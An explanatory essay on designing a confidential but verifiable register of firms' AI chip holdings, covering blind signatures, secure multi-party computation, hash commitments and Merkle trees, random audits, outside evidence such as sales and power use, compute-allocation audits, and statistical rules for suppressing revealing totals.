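In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature, which lets an official sign something without seeing it. He compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The official signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip inside. Polling officials do something similar by hand. According to *Secret Ballots In Australia*, the ballot paper carries only the list of candidates and the initials of the official who issued it, which show that the paper is genuine without identifying the voter.

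In a small example, the collector announces that a token is valid if the cube of its signature, divided by 33, leaves the token's number as the remainder. Only the collector knows how to get the signature from the token's number, by raising the number to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. Firm A chooses the token number 19 and a random blinding number, 2. It cubes the 2 to get 8 and multiplies 19 by 8 to get 152, which leaves a remainder of 20. A sends the 20 to the collector under its own name.
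2. The collector checks that A is on its list and has not yet had a token. It raises 20 to the seventh power, finds a remainder of 26 and sends that back.
3. A divides 26 by its blinding number and gets 13, which is the signature on 19. Anyone can check it, because 13 cubed is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19.

A then files its return with the numbers 19 and 13 attached, through a channel that hides where the message came from. The collector can see that the token is genuine. But it has never seen a 19 or a 13 before, and it cannot connect them with the 20 it signed for A, because another firm with a different blinding number could have ended up with the same pair. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could work out the secret behind 33.)

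The token shows that the return comes from one of the eight firms and that this firm has filed only once. To find out which firms have yet to file, the collector also has to issue receipts. A sends a second blinded number with its return. The collector signs it, and A removes the blinding and presents the signed receipt under its own name. The collector signs only one receipt per token, so if seven firms file, the eighth has no receipt to present. A can include its name in the receipt number before blinding it, so that no other firm can use the receipt.

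The firms no longer have to trust officials to keep envelopes apart, but they must check that the collector uses the same signing key for everyone. If it signed A's token with a special key, it would recognise the token when it came back. The firms also need the anonymous channel to work, because an internet address on the return would reveal who sent it. The main cost is software, but support calls about lost tokens are also awkward to handle. If A says it has lost its token, the collector cannot cancel the old one, because it never knew which one was A's.

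Chaum's company DigiCash used blind signatures for electronic money in the 1990s, but no compulsory business return seems to use them yet. An Estonian trade association gives its members one-time tokens for filing financial figures, but without blind signatures. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*, by Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, explains that the receiving servers check with the association's website that it issued the token to that company. The website therefore knows which companies have filed, though it never sees their figures.

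### A third party that passes on only totals

The firms could instead send named returns to a body outside the government, which would check them, chase late filers and forward only a total. This needs no cryptography, and the body can telephone a firm to ask whether its figure is missing a zero. NASA does part of this job for the FAA, although it passes on individual reports with the names removed, not just totals. The drawback is that the firms must place all their trust in one organisation.

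It can be hard to find someone suitable to collect the returns. The Estonian association originally planned for its board to collect the figures and remove the names. But the board consisted of the heads of competing companies, so members would have been handing their accounts to their rivals, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out.

In 2013 Boston set up a task force on women's employment, and the council that grew out of it wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from companies' own payrolls. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that no third party would at first accept the risk of holding the raw data. Azer Bestavros, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalled in Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* that the mayor had been told the study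 could not be done. A legislature could make the job more attractive by limiting the third party's liability for leaks, but firms might then wonder how carefully it would guard their figures.

Other agencies may also demand the third party's files, as the Federal Trade Commission demanded companies' copies of their census returns. The FAA's rules, however, forbid it to seek the reports from NASA or use them against pilots, except for accidents and crimes. NASA also has few names to hand over, because it has already sent back the strips.

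### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation splits the third party's job among several organisations, none of which sees a firm's figure. Suppose firms A, B and C want to add up their holdings, which are 36, 24 and 15 in units of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Three separate bodies each run a server. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum.

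Each firm splits its figure into three shares. A picks 71 and 88 at random, then chooses 77 so that the three add up to 236, which ends in 36. It sends one share to each server. B and C do the same.

| Firm | Holding | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 | Share sent to server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 71 | 88 | 77 |
| B | 24 | 10 | 45 | 69 |
| C | 15 | 52 | 31 | 32 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 75 | 33 | 64 | 78 |

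Each server adds up its own column and announces the result. The three results, 33, 64 and 78, add up to 175, which gives a total of 75.

Server 1 has seen only 71, 10 and 52, which are random numbers. Even if servers 1 and 2 combine A's shares, they learn nothing about A's holding, because the missing share could be anything from 0 to 99. All three servers would have to collude to find the 36. The modulus must be larger than any possible total. The eight firms together hold exactly 100 of these units, so a system that kept only the last two digits would report a total of zero.

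Boston used a version with two shares. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage* explains that each company added a huge random number to its pay totals. It sent the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, which passed on only their sum. The university subtracted this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the companies' combined pay totals. The companies had to trust the two organisations not to collude, which Lapets and colleagues considered reasonable where both want the project to succeed. By 2017 the study covered 114 companies with 166,705 employees, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce, and it found a wider pay gap than official statistics had suggested.

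The calculations took little computing power. Much of the work went into explaining the method to human resources staff and building a web form for them to fill in. Lapets and colleagues thought that using simple addition helped, because companies could understand what would happen to their figures.

The Estonian association's system began running in 2011, with servers at three member companies. In a small survey of its users, seven of twelve said that they had submitted their figures because of the security measures, and the other five said they would have done so anyway. But the three companies had offered their servers free and wanted as little work as possible, so one administrator set up all three and ran the calculations. Anyone who controls all three servers can add the shares together, so the firms were still trusting one person. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that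 in future each owner should run its own server.

Other deployments include a 2008 auction in which Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. In *Students and Taxes*, Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016) linked the Estonian government's tax and education records to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. The technique has therefore been used well outside the laboratory, although the farmers and the Estonian companies took part voluntarily.

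Massachusetts has combined secure computation with a legal duty to report, but the arrangement protects less than firms might assume. Under a 2024 law, employers with at least 100 workers must give the state a copy of the report on race, sex and job category that they send to the federal government. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs* say that individual reports will not be public records. But employers do not disguise their figures before sending them. The state's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) explains that researchers extracted the numbers from readable forms, on offline computers in a room with controlled access, and used secure computation only for the analysis that followed. Secure computation protected the data from theft and careless handling during the analysis, but the state had already received every employer's form.

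Good cryptography does not make employers file, and the forms in the 2026 report covered only about 37 percent of the private-sector workforce concerned. Some forms were illegible, and others did not cover Massachusetts workplaces. Mayank Varia, who led the cryptographic work, put first-year participation at 30 to 40 percent, according to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*.

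### What the answer gives away

In the example with three firms, every server follows the protocol and nobody sees a rival's figure. But B knows that the total is 75 and that its own holding is 24, so it can work out that A and C hold 51 between them. If B and C share their figures, they can subtract both from the total and find that A holds exactly 36. The method hides the inputs, but it can't prevent firms from using the total to infer something about them.

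Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) studied this problem in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, using the Boston pay calculation. The usual definitions of security count a protocol as safe if it reveals nothing beyond the answer, no matter how much the answer itself reveals. Protection improves with the number of participants, so Boston's 114 companies were much better protected than three AI developers would be.

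The organisers can also ask for an answer that reveals too much. The Estonian servers sorted each financial indicator separately and gave the association's board the full list of values, not just totals. The list had no names on it, and the board passed it on to the members. That may be tolerable in an industry of many similar firms, but in the invented register such a list would expose A. However well the servers protect the inputs, someone still has to decide whether an answer is safe to publish.

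### Which fines survive

All of these methods still let a collector punish a firm for not filing, except the postcard, because a dishonest firm can send one without filing a return.

| Method | Fine for not filing | Fine for a false return |
|---|---|---|
| Separate office with the names | Yes | Yes, while the key exists and a court can open it |
| Two envelopes | Yes, but not for a blank sheet | No, once staff have mixed the inner envelopes |
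| Envelope and postcard | Only if no firm sends a false postcard | No |
| Blind tokens and receipts | Yes | No |
| Third party | Yes, if it must report missing firms | Yes, if it keeps the named returns and may disclose them |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Only if someone can reopen the return |

Compulsory voting in Australia suggests that a fine for not filing can achieve a lot by itself. The law requires voters to mark their ballot papers as well as turn up, and the courts have upheld this. But the Australian Electoral Commission's *Compulsory voting in Australia* (2006) explains that, because the ballot is secret, officials can check only that a voter came and received a ballot paper. Those who don't turn up may get a penalty notice. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the case of a man who got one over the 2016 election.

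Turnout rose from under 60 percent in 1922 to over 91 percent in 1925, the first election at which voting was compulsory. In 2001, 4.8 percent of votes for the lower house were invalid and 22 percent of those were blank, so only about 1 percent of voters handed in a blank paper, although nobody could have punished the rest for doing the same. A collector should not expect firms to be as obliging, because a firm that hides half its chips may gain a great deal, while a voter gains nothing by leaving the paper blank.

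A firm that files a false return can mislead its rivals and still learn their true combined total. Suppose that B enters 4 instead of 24, so the published total falls to 55. B subtracts its 4 and still learns that A and C hold 51. But A subtracts its own 36 and concludes that its rivals hold 19, when they hold 39. Nobody can trace the error to B.

Honest mistakes are just as hard to trace. Lapets and colleagues warn that one wrong entry spoils the whole result and often can't be corrected afterwards. They therefore wanted companies to be able to replace their figures if they noticed an error. This doesn't solve the problem of dishonest firms, which will leave their false figures in place.

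A firm can be fined for lying only if someone can reopen its return. With secure multi-party computation, the three servers could recombine their shares of B's return, and a law could require them to do so on a court order. No single official could open the return alone. Alternatively, each firm could lodge a commitment, a code that fixes its figure without revealing it, which inspectors could later check against the firm's records. Either arrangement weakens the promise of anonymity, because B has to trust whoever decides when to open the return.

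### Recognising a firm by its return

Blind tokens, a perfect anonymous channel and a common filing date would still not hide firm A, because the size of its return, 3,600, identifies it.

Secret ballots avoid this problem because each paper counts once and a vote for the winning party looks like millions of others. In the invented register, no two returns are alike, and the largest is 24 times the size of the smallest. A third party that forwards only a total, or a group of servers that computes one, is safer because the government never sees the individual figures.

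Even then, an unusually large figure can reveal something about the company that filed it. In March 2018 nine companies used the Boston system to add up their dealings with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted no number above 4,294,967,295, and one company's figure was larger. Lapets and colleagues raised the limit mid-session without opening anyone's return, but they had already learned that this company's figure exceeded the old limit. The leak did little harm, since readers could have inferred as much from published earnings reports. It happened because one participant was far larger than the programmers had expected, and a register of AI computing power could easily have such a participant.

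A return with several figures is even easier to recognise. The Estonian association realised that revenue, staff numbers and profit together could identify some of its members, so it sorted each indicator separately. A register covering chips, electricity use and number of sites would have the same problem. It might have to collect each figure on a separate slip, and staff could then no longer check a firm's figures against each other.

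Even with a common filing date, timing can identify a firm. If a return arrives two minutes after A's lawyer calls to ask where to send it, the collector can tell whose it is without reading the figures. NASA removes or generalises dates and times as well as names, according to its *UAS Safety*. A collector could hold all returns unopened until the deadline and then shuffle them.

The format of a return can be just as revealing. Massachusetts employers filed typed and handwritten forms as computer files, and either the handwriting or the file's properties could point to a company. Australian polling stations give every voter the same paper and a pencil. A register could do the equivalent with a web form that has boxes for numbers and no room for comments. That would suit chip counts but not written accounts of what a model can do.

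A collector can disguise the size of each return without servers or a third party. It gives each of eight firms 100 blind tokens, and each token marked "full" stands for 50,000 H100-equivalents. Firm A returns 72 tokens marked "full" and 28 marked "empty", while Firm H returns 3 full and 97 empty. The 800 tokens are otherwise identical, and the collector counts 200 full ones, for a total of 10 million H100-equivalents. The total is correct if every firm told the truth, but the collector cannot tell whether two firms hold all the chips or eight firms hold equal shares.

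## Checking that the returns are true

An auditor checks a return by comparing it with the firm's own records. If the return is unlinked, the auditor doesn't know whose records to ask for. The collector could audit all eight firms in the invented register and check its findings against the eight nameless returns, but it would then know every firm's holding. A sealed return avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep it safe until an inspector opens it. If the collector keeps it, the firm has to trust the collector's staff and computers. If the firm keeps it, the collector has to trust the firm not to rewrite the figure before an inspection.

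### Commitments

A commitment lets the firm keep its return but not rewrite it undetected. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that, for practical purposes, only the original text produces that code and nobody can work back from the code to the text. Firm A would use a hash function as follows.

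1. A writes out its return, "Firm A, first quarter, 3,600", and adds a random number about 39 digits long.
2. A runs the whole text through the hash function and sends the resulting code to the collector, under its own name, by the deadline. It keeps the text.
3. After the deadline, the collector draws some of the firms by lot.
4. If the collector draws A, A hands over the text and the random number. An inspector hashes them and compares the result with the code that A filed.
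5. The inspector then compares the 3,600 with A's purchase records and with the machines themselves.

If the two codes differ, A has falsified its return since the deadline or lost the original. The law should treat both as violations, because otherwise a dishonest firm could claim to have lost the original. But matching codes do not prove that a return is true. If C commits to 1,000 when it holds 1,500, it can hand over the same false 1,000 and the codes will match. The inspector will discover the lie only by checking C's records or counting its chips. The commitment prevents C from changing the 1,000 to 1,500 when it hears that inspectors are coming.

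The random number is needed because a chip count is easy to guess. Measured in thousands, A's holding is a whole number between 0 and 10,000. Without the random number, a rival could hash all 10,001 possible returns and see which one gave A's code. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could do this in about a hundredth of a second. Adding the random number means the rival would have to try every possible random number for each possible holding. At a trillion hashes a second, testing a single holding would take about 10^19 years.

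The collector now has eight codes but no figures, so it needs another way to compute the total, such as secure multi-party computation. A dishonest firm might then commit to its true holding but enter a smaller one in the computation. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this. It lets a firm prove that its data satisfy a rule, here that the two figures are equal, without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) dates these proofs to 1985 and includes them among the tools for tracking warheads under a treaty.

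### Opening a declaration one site at a time

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear sites early in any talks. North Korea had good reason to refuse, because if the talks collapsed, the Americans would still have a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats would arrive with a code of 256 or 512 bits, short enough to write on a piece of paper, that committed them to the entire declaration. They would then reveal the declaration site by site as the talks progressed.

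A single hash of the whole declaration would not allow this, because checking it would require the whole text. Philippe and colleagues therefore arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. Suppose firm A has eight data centres. It hashes each centre's entry separately, using a different random number for each. It then joins the eight codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four codes. It repeats this step to get two codes, and then a single top code, which it files.

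If an inspector asks about the third data centre, A hands over that entry and its random number. It also hands over the code for the fourth centre, the code for the first two centres together, and the code for the last four together. The inspector can then recompute the top code and confirm that the entry was there from the start, without learning anything about the other seven centres.

A firm could still leave a data centre out of the tree. Philippe and colleagues address the same problem in North Korea by laying a grid over the country's map, with points roughly a mile apart. Each of the 151,200 points has a place in the tree, even though they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If the Americans suspect an undeclared site, they name the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether it declared a site there. If it did, both sides can wait for a scheduled inspection; otherwise, a special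 inspection follows. Because North Korea cannot add a site later, it has good reason to declare everything at the start.

The same grid would work for data centres, which are much harder to hide than warheads. At that spacing, the mainland United States, excluding Alaska, would need about 5.2 million points. The tree would be 23 levels deep, so a firm would hand over 23 codes to prove what it had declared at any one place, which is trivial for a computer.

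Each entry can contain further sealed information. In the North Korean design, opening an entry first reveals a site's type, location and status, while the number of warheads stays hidden by another hash until shortly before an inspection. An AI firm could reveal a building's address first, its chip count when inspectors arrive, and its list of computing jobs only if a dispute required it. Each commitment also includes a second random number, which the inspectors supply. The firm could not have known that number in advance, so it cannot pass off last year's commitment as a new one.

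These guarantees hold only while the hash function remains secure. Cryptographers usually break a hash function by finding a collision, meaning two texts with the same hash. Researchers have done this with SHA-1, once a common standard, by making two different PDF files with the same hash. A firm that could do the same might prepare one return showing 3,600 and another showing 2,600, then choose between them once it knew what the inspectors had found. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions so that the result stays secure as long as any one of them does, and making new commitments if doubts arise.

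The collector also needs a digital signature to prove that a code came from A, and signatures may need replacing sooner. US security agencies and eight large technology companies have called for a rapid move to methods that resist quantum computers, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. A collector that plans to keep commitments for ten years should use these methods from the start.

### The odds of opening a false return

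Suppose the collector picks two of the eight firms at random each quarter and opens their returns. Each firm then has a one-in-four chance of being checked. If a firm lies every quarter, and inspectors recognise every false return they open, its chance of going undetected for a year is 0.75^4, or about 32 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the share of returns opened.

| Share of returns opened each quarter | Chance of staying closed for one year | Two years | Three years |
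|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 59% | 34% | 20% |
| One in four | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| One in two | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Honest firms are as likely as dishonest ones to have their returns opened. If the collector opens one return in four, an honest firm has only a 3 percent chance of keeping all its returns closed for three years. Random opening therefore delays disclosure to inspectors but rarely prevents it over several years.

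A firm that lies in only one quarter has a 75 percent chance of escaping that quarter's draw. The collector can lower this chance by letting inspectors who draw a firm also open its earlier returns, since the old commitments still bind it. A firm that lies in January then faces four draws in the first year that could expose the lie, and its chance of escape falls back to 32 percent.

The collector also has to keep every firm in every draw, including those it has already inspected. If each of the eight firms had exactly one inspection a year, a firm inspected in January would know that it could safely lie until December. Philippe and colleagues expected random selection to give the United States more confidence, although North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with the sites that the Americans already knew about. A firm that could choose would do the same. The collector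 should not choose freely either, because firms might suspect it of picking on them. It could draw numbered balls in front of the firms' observers.

Equal odds are fair to firms but inefficient for checking a total. The total is 1.5 percent too low if H reports nothing, but 7.2 percent too low if A understates its holding by a fifth. Auditors who care about the total would therefore open large returns more often. If they opened an average of two returns a quarter, with odds proportional to holdings, A's return would have a 72 percent chance of being opened each quarter and H's only 3 percent. A needs secrecy most but would get the least, with a 0.6 percent chance of going unopened for a year, compared with 89 percent for H.

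Inspectors may not need to see the figure to check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording what runs on a developer's machines by tapping their network cables. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the records. It can later require the developer to put a random subset of the records into a secure computer that both sides trust, which produces an answer in a format agreed beforehand. For a chip register, the answer could be "true" or "false", so an honest firm would reveal only that its return was true. It would be difficult to build a computer that both a regulator and a secretive company trust.

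### Checks from outside the return

An inspector who opens C's return and finds 1,000 still needs independent evidence of what C has. There are good sources of such evidence for computing power. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) cites as advantages that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. An inspectorate could therefore visit all of those companies.

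The collector can start by comparing returns with chip sales, because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and they know how many each customer bought. If the makers delivered 1,500 to C and C reports 1,000, C has to explain the other 500. It may have sold them, stored them or leased them to A. If it leased them, the collector should check that one of the two firms has counted them. The US government already collects a small part of this information. Under a rule of November 2026, exporters can ship advanced chips to American-owned buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, without a licence if they report the shipments monthly, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. These reports cover some of the chips that American firms install abroad, but none that they install at home.

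Cloud bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated using these records as possible today. The bills can also expose a developer that splits a training run into smaller jobs to stay under a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers' data would probably be enough to catch this. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a firm that owns its data centres has no cloud bill. So the check would work best on smaller developers that rent their chips, and it might miss A entirely.

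Electricity use is harder to hide. If each H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 500,000 that C left out would need 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. However, the inspector has to know which chips are in the building to estimate computing capacity from a meter reading. A reading of 1,400 megawatts implies a million H100-equivalents at that rate, but two million if the chips are twice as efficient. Chips that are switched off do not show up. It is also hard to tell from power use what the chips are being used for, since a climate simulation can look much like AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often the two are confused.

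Inspectors can settle many of these questions by going inside and counting. To stop a firm from showing them the same chips in two buildings, they would need to record serial numbers or attach tags, as Philippe and colleagues suggest for weapons. Firms will object that an inspector also sees how they arrange and cool their machines. Governments had the same argument in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that each visit gave one side both reassurance and an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

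Employees can report what meters cannot detect, such as a second set of accounts. A large deception requires many people to keep quiet. If, for illustration, 50 people know about it and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. People who work together seldom decide independently, but a larger deception is still more likely to be reported. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. A hardware register would have to protect accountants and data-centre engineers too, because they know how many chips there are.

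The more precisely officials can check a return, the less it can keep secret from them. If delivery records and electricity meters show them that C has between 1,450 and 1,550, a sealed return of 1,500 hides almost nothing from them, however good its cryptography. Rivals may still not know the figure if the evidence stays inside the government, although anyone can see some of it, such as the size of a building. War on the Rocks describes the same trade-off in arms control, where measures that increase assurance may reveal something valuable, and limiting what they reveal leaves more doubt.

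### Auditing how firms use their computing power

Outside evidence is much better at showing how many chips a firm has than how it uses them. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a way to check how chips are used. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and want outsiders to be able to confirm that a company has done so. The proposal has four steps.

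1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long and with what data.
2. It converts all chip-hours to a common unit, estimates how much capacity was idle, and classifies each job according to whether it helped to make models more capable. AI systems and human staff share the work of classification.
3. It publishes the resulting percentages, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It also describes some of the projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities, for example 30 drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used.
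4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Other research takes 4 percent, filters against misuse take another 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers in ways that also feed back into training.

These disclosures would carry the company's name, so they would not be anonymous. But they would give percentages, which do not reveal how many chips a company has, so A and H could publish identical figures despite their difference in size. They would also reveal a company's priorities, which might interest rivals just as much. Lifland (2026) argued for such audits a week earlier in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a post from the AI Futures Project, and thought publication desirable but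 less essential than verification. A government could therefore collect the figures as sealed returns that only the auditor may open.

The random sample of projects would be a strong check on classification if the auditor could recognise a mislabelled project. If a tenth of the computing power labelled as other research really goes to capabilities, the chance that all 30 sampled projects miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the share is a fiftieth, the chance is 55 percent. But mislabelling is hard to recognise, because the company writes the project descriptions and the line between the two kinds of research is blurred. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define it crisply. A sample drawn from the log also cannot find a job that the company never logged. Lifland therefore gives the auditor two tasks, which are to confirm that the visible computing power goes where the company claims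 and that none is hidden elsewhere.

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat the scheme. Five attack the logging of jobs, and two affect how the company turns its log into a published figure. They worry most that a company might use computing power outside its own accounts or misclassify capabilities research. Both can happen without anyone setting out to deceive, because staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favor. The proposal would make companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. Executives might still lie, and employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

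Dean and Larsen claim that auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This estimate depends on audit measures beyond the four steps, which they consider too weak on their own to verify a slowdown, and nobody has yet tested the proposed system. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

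How much the 6 percent error would matter depends on what it is a percentage of. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's computing power. If the error is 6 percent of the reported figure, a company that reports 15 percent is using at most 15.9 percent, which hardly matters. If it is 6 percent of all the company's computing power, the true figure could be as high as 21 percent, two-fifths above the cap.

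### What governments can verify now

Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on what developers themselves reported. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure for training compute was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every training run it should have.

Critics of SB 53 object that it lacks systematic verification. California can fine a large developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but the act does not set up regular checks to find such statements. The threat of a fine, together with protection for employees who speak up, could plausibly keep most companies honest about claims that many employees could contradict, but is less likely to keep them honest about a number that only three people in the finance department have seen. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures they propose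 into the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, but only until companies can make them in documents that carry more serious liability, such as their financial reports.

Better hardware could eventually help. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track how many operations it performs. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because a chip's owner can access them through the firmware. He cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

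David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools for verifying an AI treaty were still not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but his view agrees with Ansari's. A collector that starts work before they are ready will have to rely on invoices, electricity meters and visits. It can still require commitments from the first quarter, since they cost almost nothing, and firms would have to keep the records behind them. If better tools arrive in 2032, inspectors could use them to check what a firm claimed in 2027.

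## Testing whether a total can be published

Once the collector trusts the returns, it can add them up, but publishing some of the totals would expose a firm. Before statisticians release a table, they test each figure, called a cell, to see whether a reader could use it to work out what one firm reported.

A total hides a firm's figure because readers don't know how much of it each firm reported. *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables* (Massell, 2006) calls this the source of uncertainty that agencies rely on most often when they write their rules. The total gives much less protection under dominance, when one or two firms account for most of it, because it is close to what those firms reported.

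A statistical office usually works in this order.

1. It lists every table it plans to publish, with all the row and column totals, and any other published table that shows the same figures.
2. It combines each company's returns, so that a company with five data centres in a region counts as one reporter there and not as five.
3. It tests each cell against a rule and withholds those that fail. This is primary suppression.
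4. It withholds other cells, or merges some, so that nobody can recover the first ones by subtraction. Withholding these extra cells is secondary suppression.
5. It audits the result by calculating how closely a reader could estimate each withheld figure.
6. It sends the table to reviewers with the power to stop it.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Recommended Practices For Federal Agencies*, guidance from a group of statisticians convened by the US budget office, advises each agency to put one board or officer in charge of reviewing tables before publication. A small office with one register could manage with a single reviewer, as long as someone else drew up the table.

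Suppose the collector of the invented register wants to publish a total for each of four regions as well as the national total. The eight firms have spread their chips as follows, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Firm | North | Islands | East | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 3,600 |
| B | 150 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 2,400 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 700 | 770 | 1,500 |
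| D | 0 | 30 | 400 | 470 | 900 |
| E | 0 | 30 | 300 | 370 | 700 |
| F | 0 | 30 | 200 | 270 | 500 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,380 | 90 | 3,950 | 4,580 | 10,000 |

The public would see at most the bottom row.

### Counting the reporters

The simplest test is the threshold rule. If *N* firms contribute to a cell, the office withholds it when

*N* < *n*,

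and *n* is normally 3. A cell with one reporter is simply that firm's return. Two reporters are no better, because each can find the other's figure by subtraction, like the owners of the two fruit stores. With three, no firm can do this alone.

sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter that accompanies European software for protecting tables, advises against raising the threshold to guard against firms that pool their figures. Three firms in a cell of four could do this to find the fourth firm's figure. In one of the chapter's examples, 99 of the 100 companies in a cell are listed on the stock market and have to publish the figures in question, so anyone can subtract those figures from the total to find the hundredth. A threshold that guarded against this would have to be 101, and the office would then withhold almost everything.

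The threshold rule also ignores the relative sizes of the reporters. In another of the handbook's examples, a region has 51 mining companies, one of which has 99 percent of the turnover. The cell passes any reasonable threshold, but its total is a very good estimate of the big company's turnover. Likewise, the North passes with three reporters, although A owns 87 percent of the chips there.

### Measuring dominance

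The (n,k) rule deals with size. Put the contributions to a cell in order from the largest, *x*₁, to the smallest, *x*ₙ being the *n*th largest, and call their total *X*. The office withholds the cell if

*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*.

Under a (1,60) rule, for instance, no firm may supply more than 60 percent of a published figure, so the North would fail. The US Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service had a nearly identical rule, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a survey of 14 agencies from the early 2000s.

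A rule based only on the largest firm's share can miss a serious exposure. Suppose a cell's total is 100,000 and its two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The cell passes a (1,90) rule because the largest firm supplies only half of the total. But the second firm can subtract its 49,000 and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high. sdcTools uses this example to argue that a rule must account for what the second firm knows. A rule with *n* = 2 does so indirectly.

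### Deriving the p% rule

The p% rule starts from the subtraction itself. The second-largest reporter knows *X*, because the office has published it, and *x*₂, because that is its own figure. It subtracts one from the other and uses the result as an estimate of *x*₁:

*X* − *x*₂ = *x*₁ + (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

The part in brackets is everything that the smaller firms reported, and it is also the amount by which the estimate is too high. If the office wants the estimate to be wrong by at least *p* percent of the true figure, it may publish the cell only if

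*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

Here *p* is a percentage chosen by the office, not the probability of exposure used in the earlier calculation about fines. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which runs compulsory surveys of companies' foreign investments, used a version of this rule. It added up what every firm except the two largest had reported, and withheld the cell if the sum was no more than a certain percentage of the largest firm's figure.

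The office needs to test only this one pair of firms. When firm *i* estimates firm *j*'s figure in this way, the error as a share of the true figure is (*X* − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)/*x*ⱼ. The numerator is smallest when *i* and *j* are the two largest firms, and the denominator is largest when *j* is the largest firm. So if the second-largest firm can't closely estimate the largest firm's figure, no single firm can closely estimate any other's.

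A cell with one or two reporters fails the rule whatever value of *p* the office has chosen, because the smaller firms' total is zero, which is less than any percentage of *x*₁.

With *p* = 15, the five cells in the bottom row of the register give these results.

| Cell | Smaller firms' total | Minimum needed | Error in the second firm's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 4,000 | 540 | 111% | Publish |
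| South | 2,130 | 210 | 152% | Publish |
| East | 1,750 | 180 | 146% | Publish |
| Islands | 30 | 4.5 | 100% | Publish |
| North | 30 | 180 | 2.5% | Withhold |

The national total passes easily, because B can conclude only that A has at most 7,600, more than twice the actual figure. The total for the North fails. B can subtract its own 150 from 1,380 and get 1,230, when A has 1,200. C can also get closer than the 15 percent the collector wants, since subtracting its own 30 gives 1,350, which is 12.5 percent too high. Even an outsider who takes the regional total as an estimate of A's holding overestimates it by only 15 percent.

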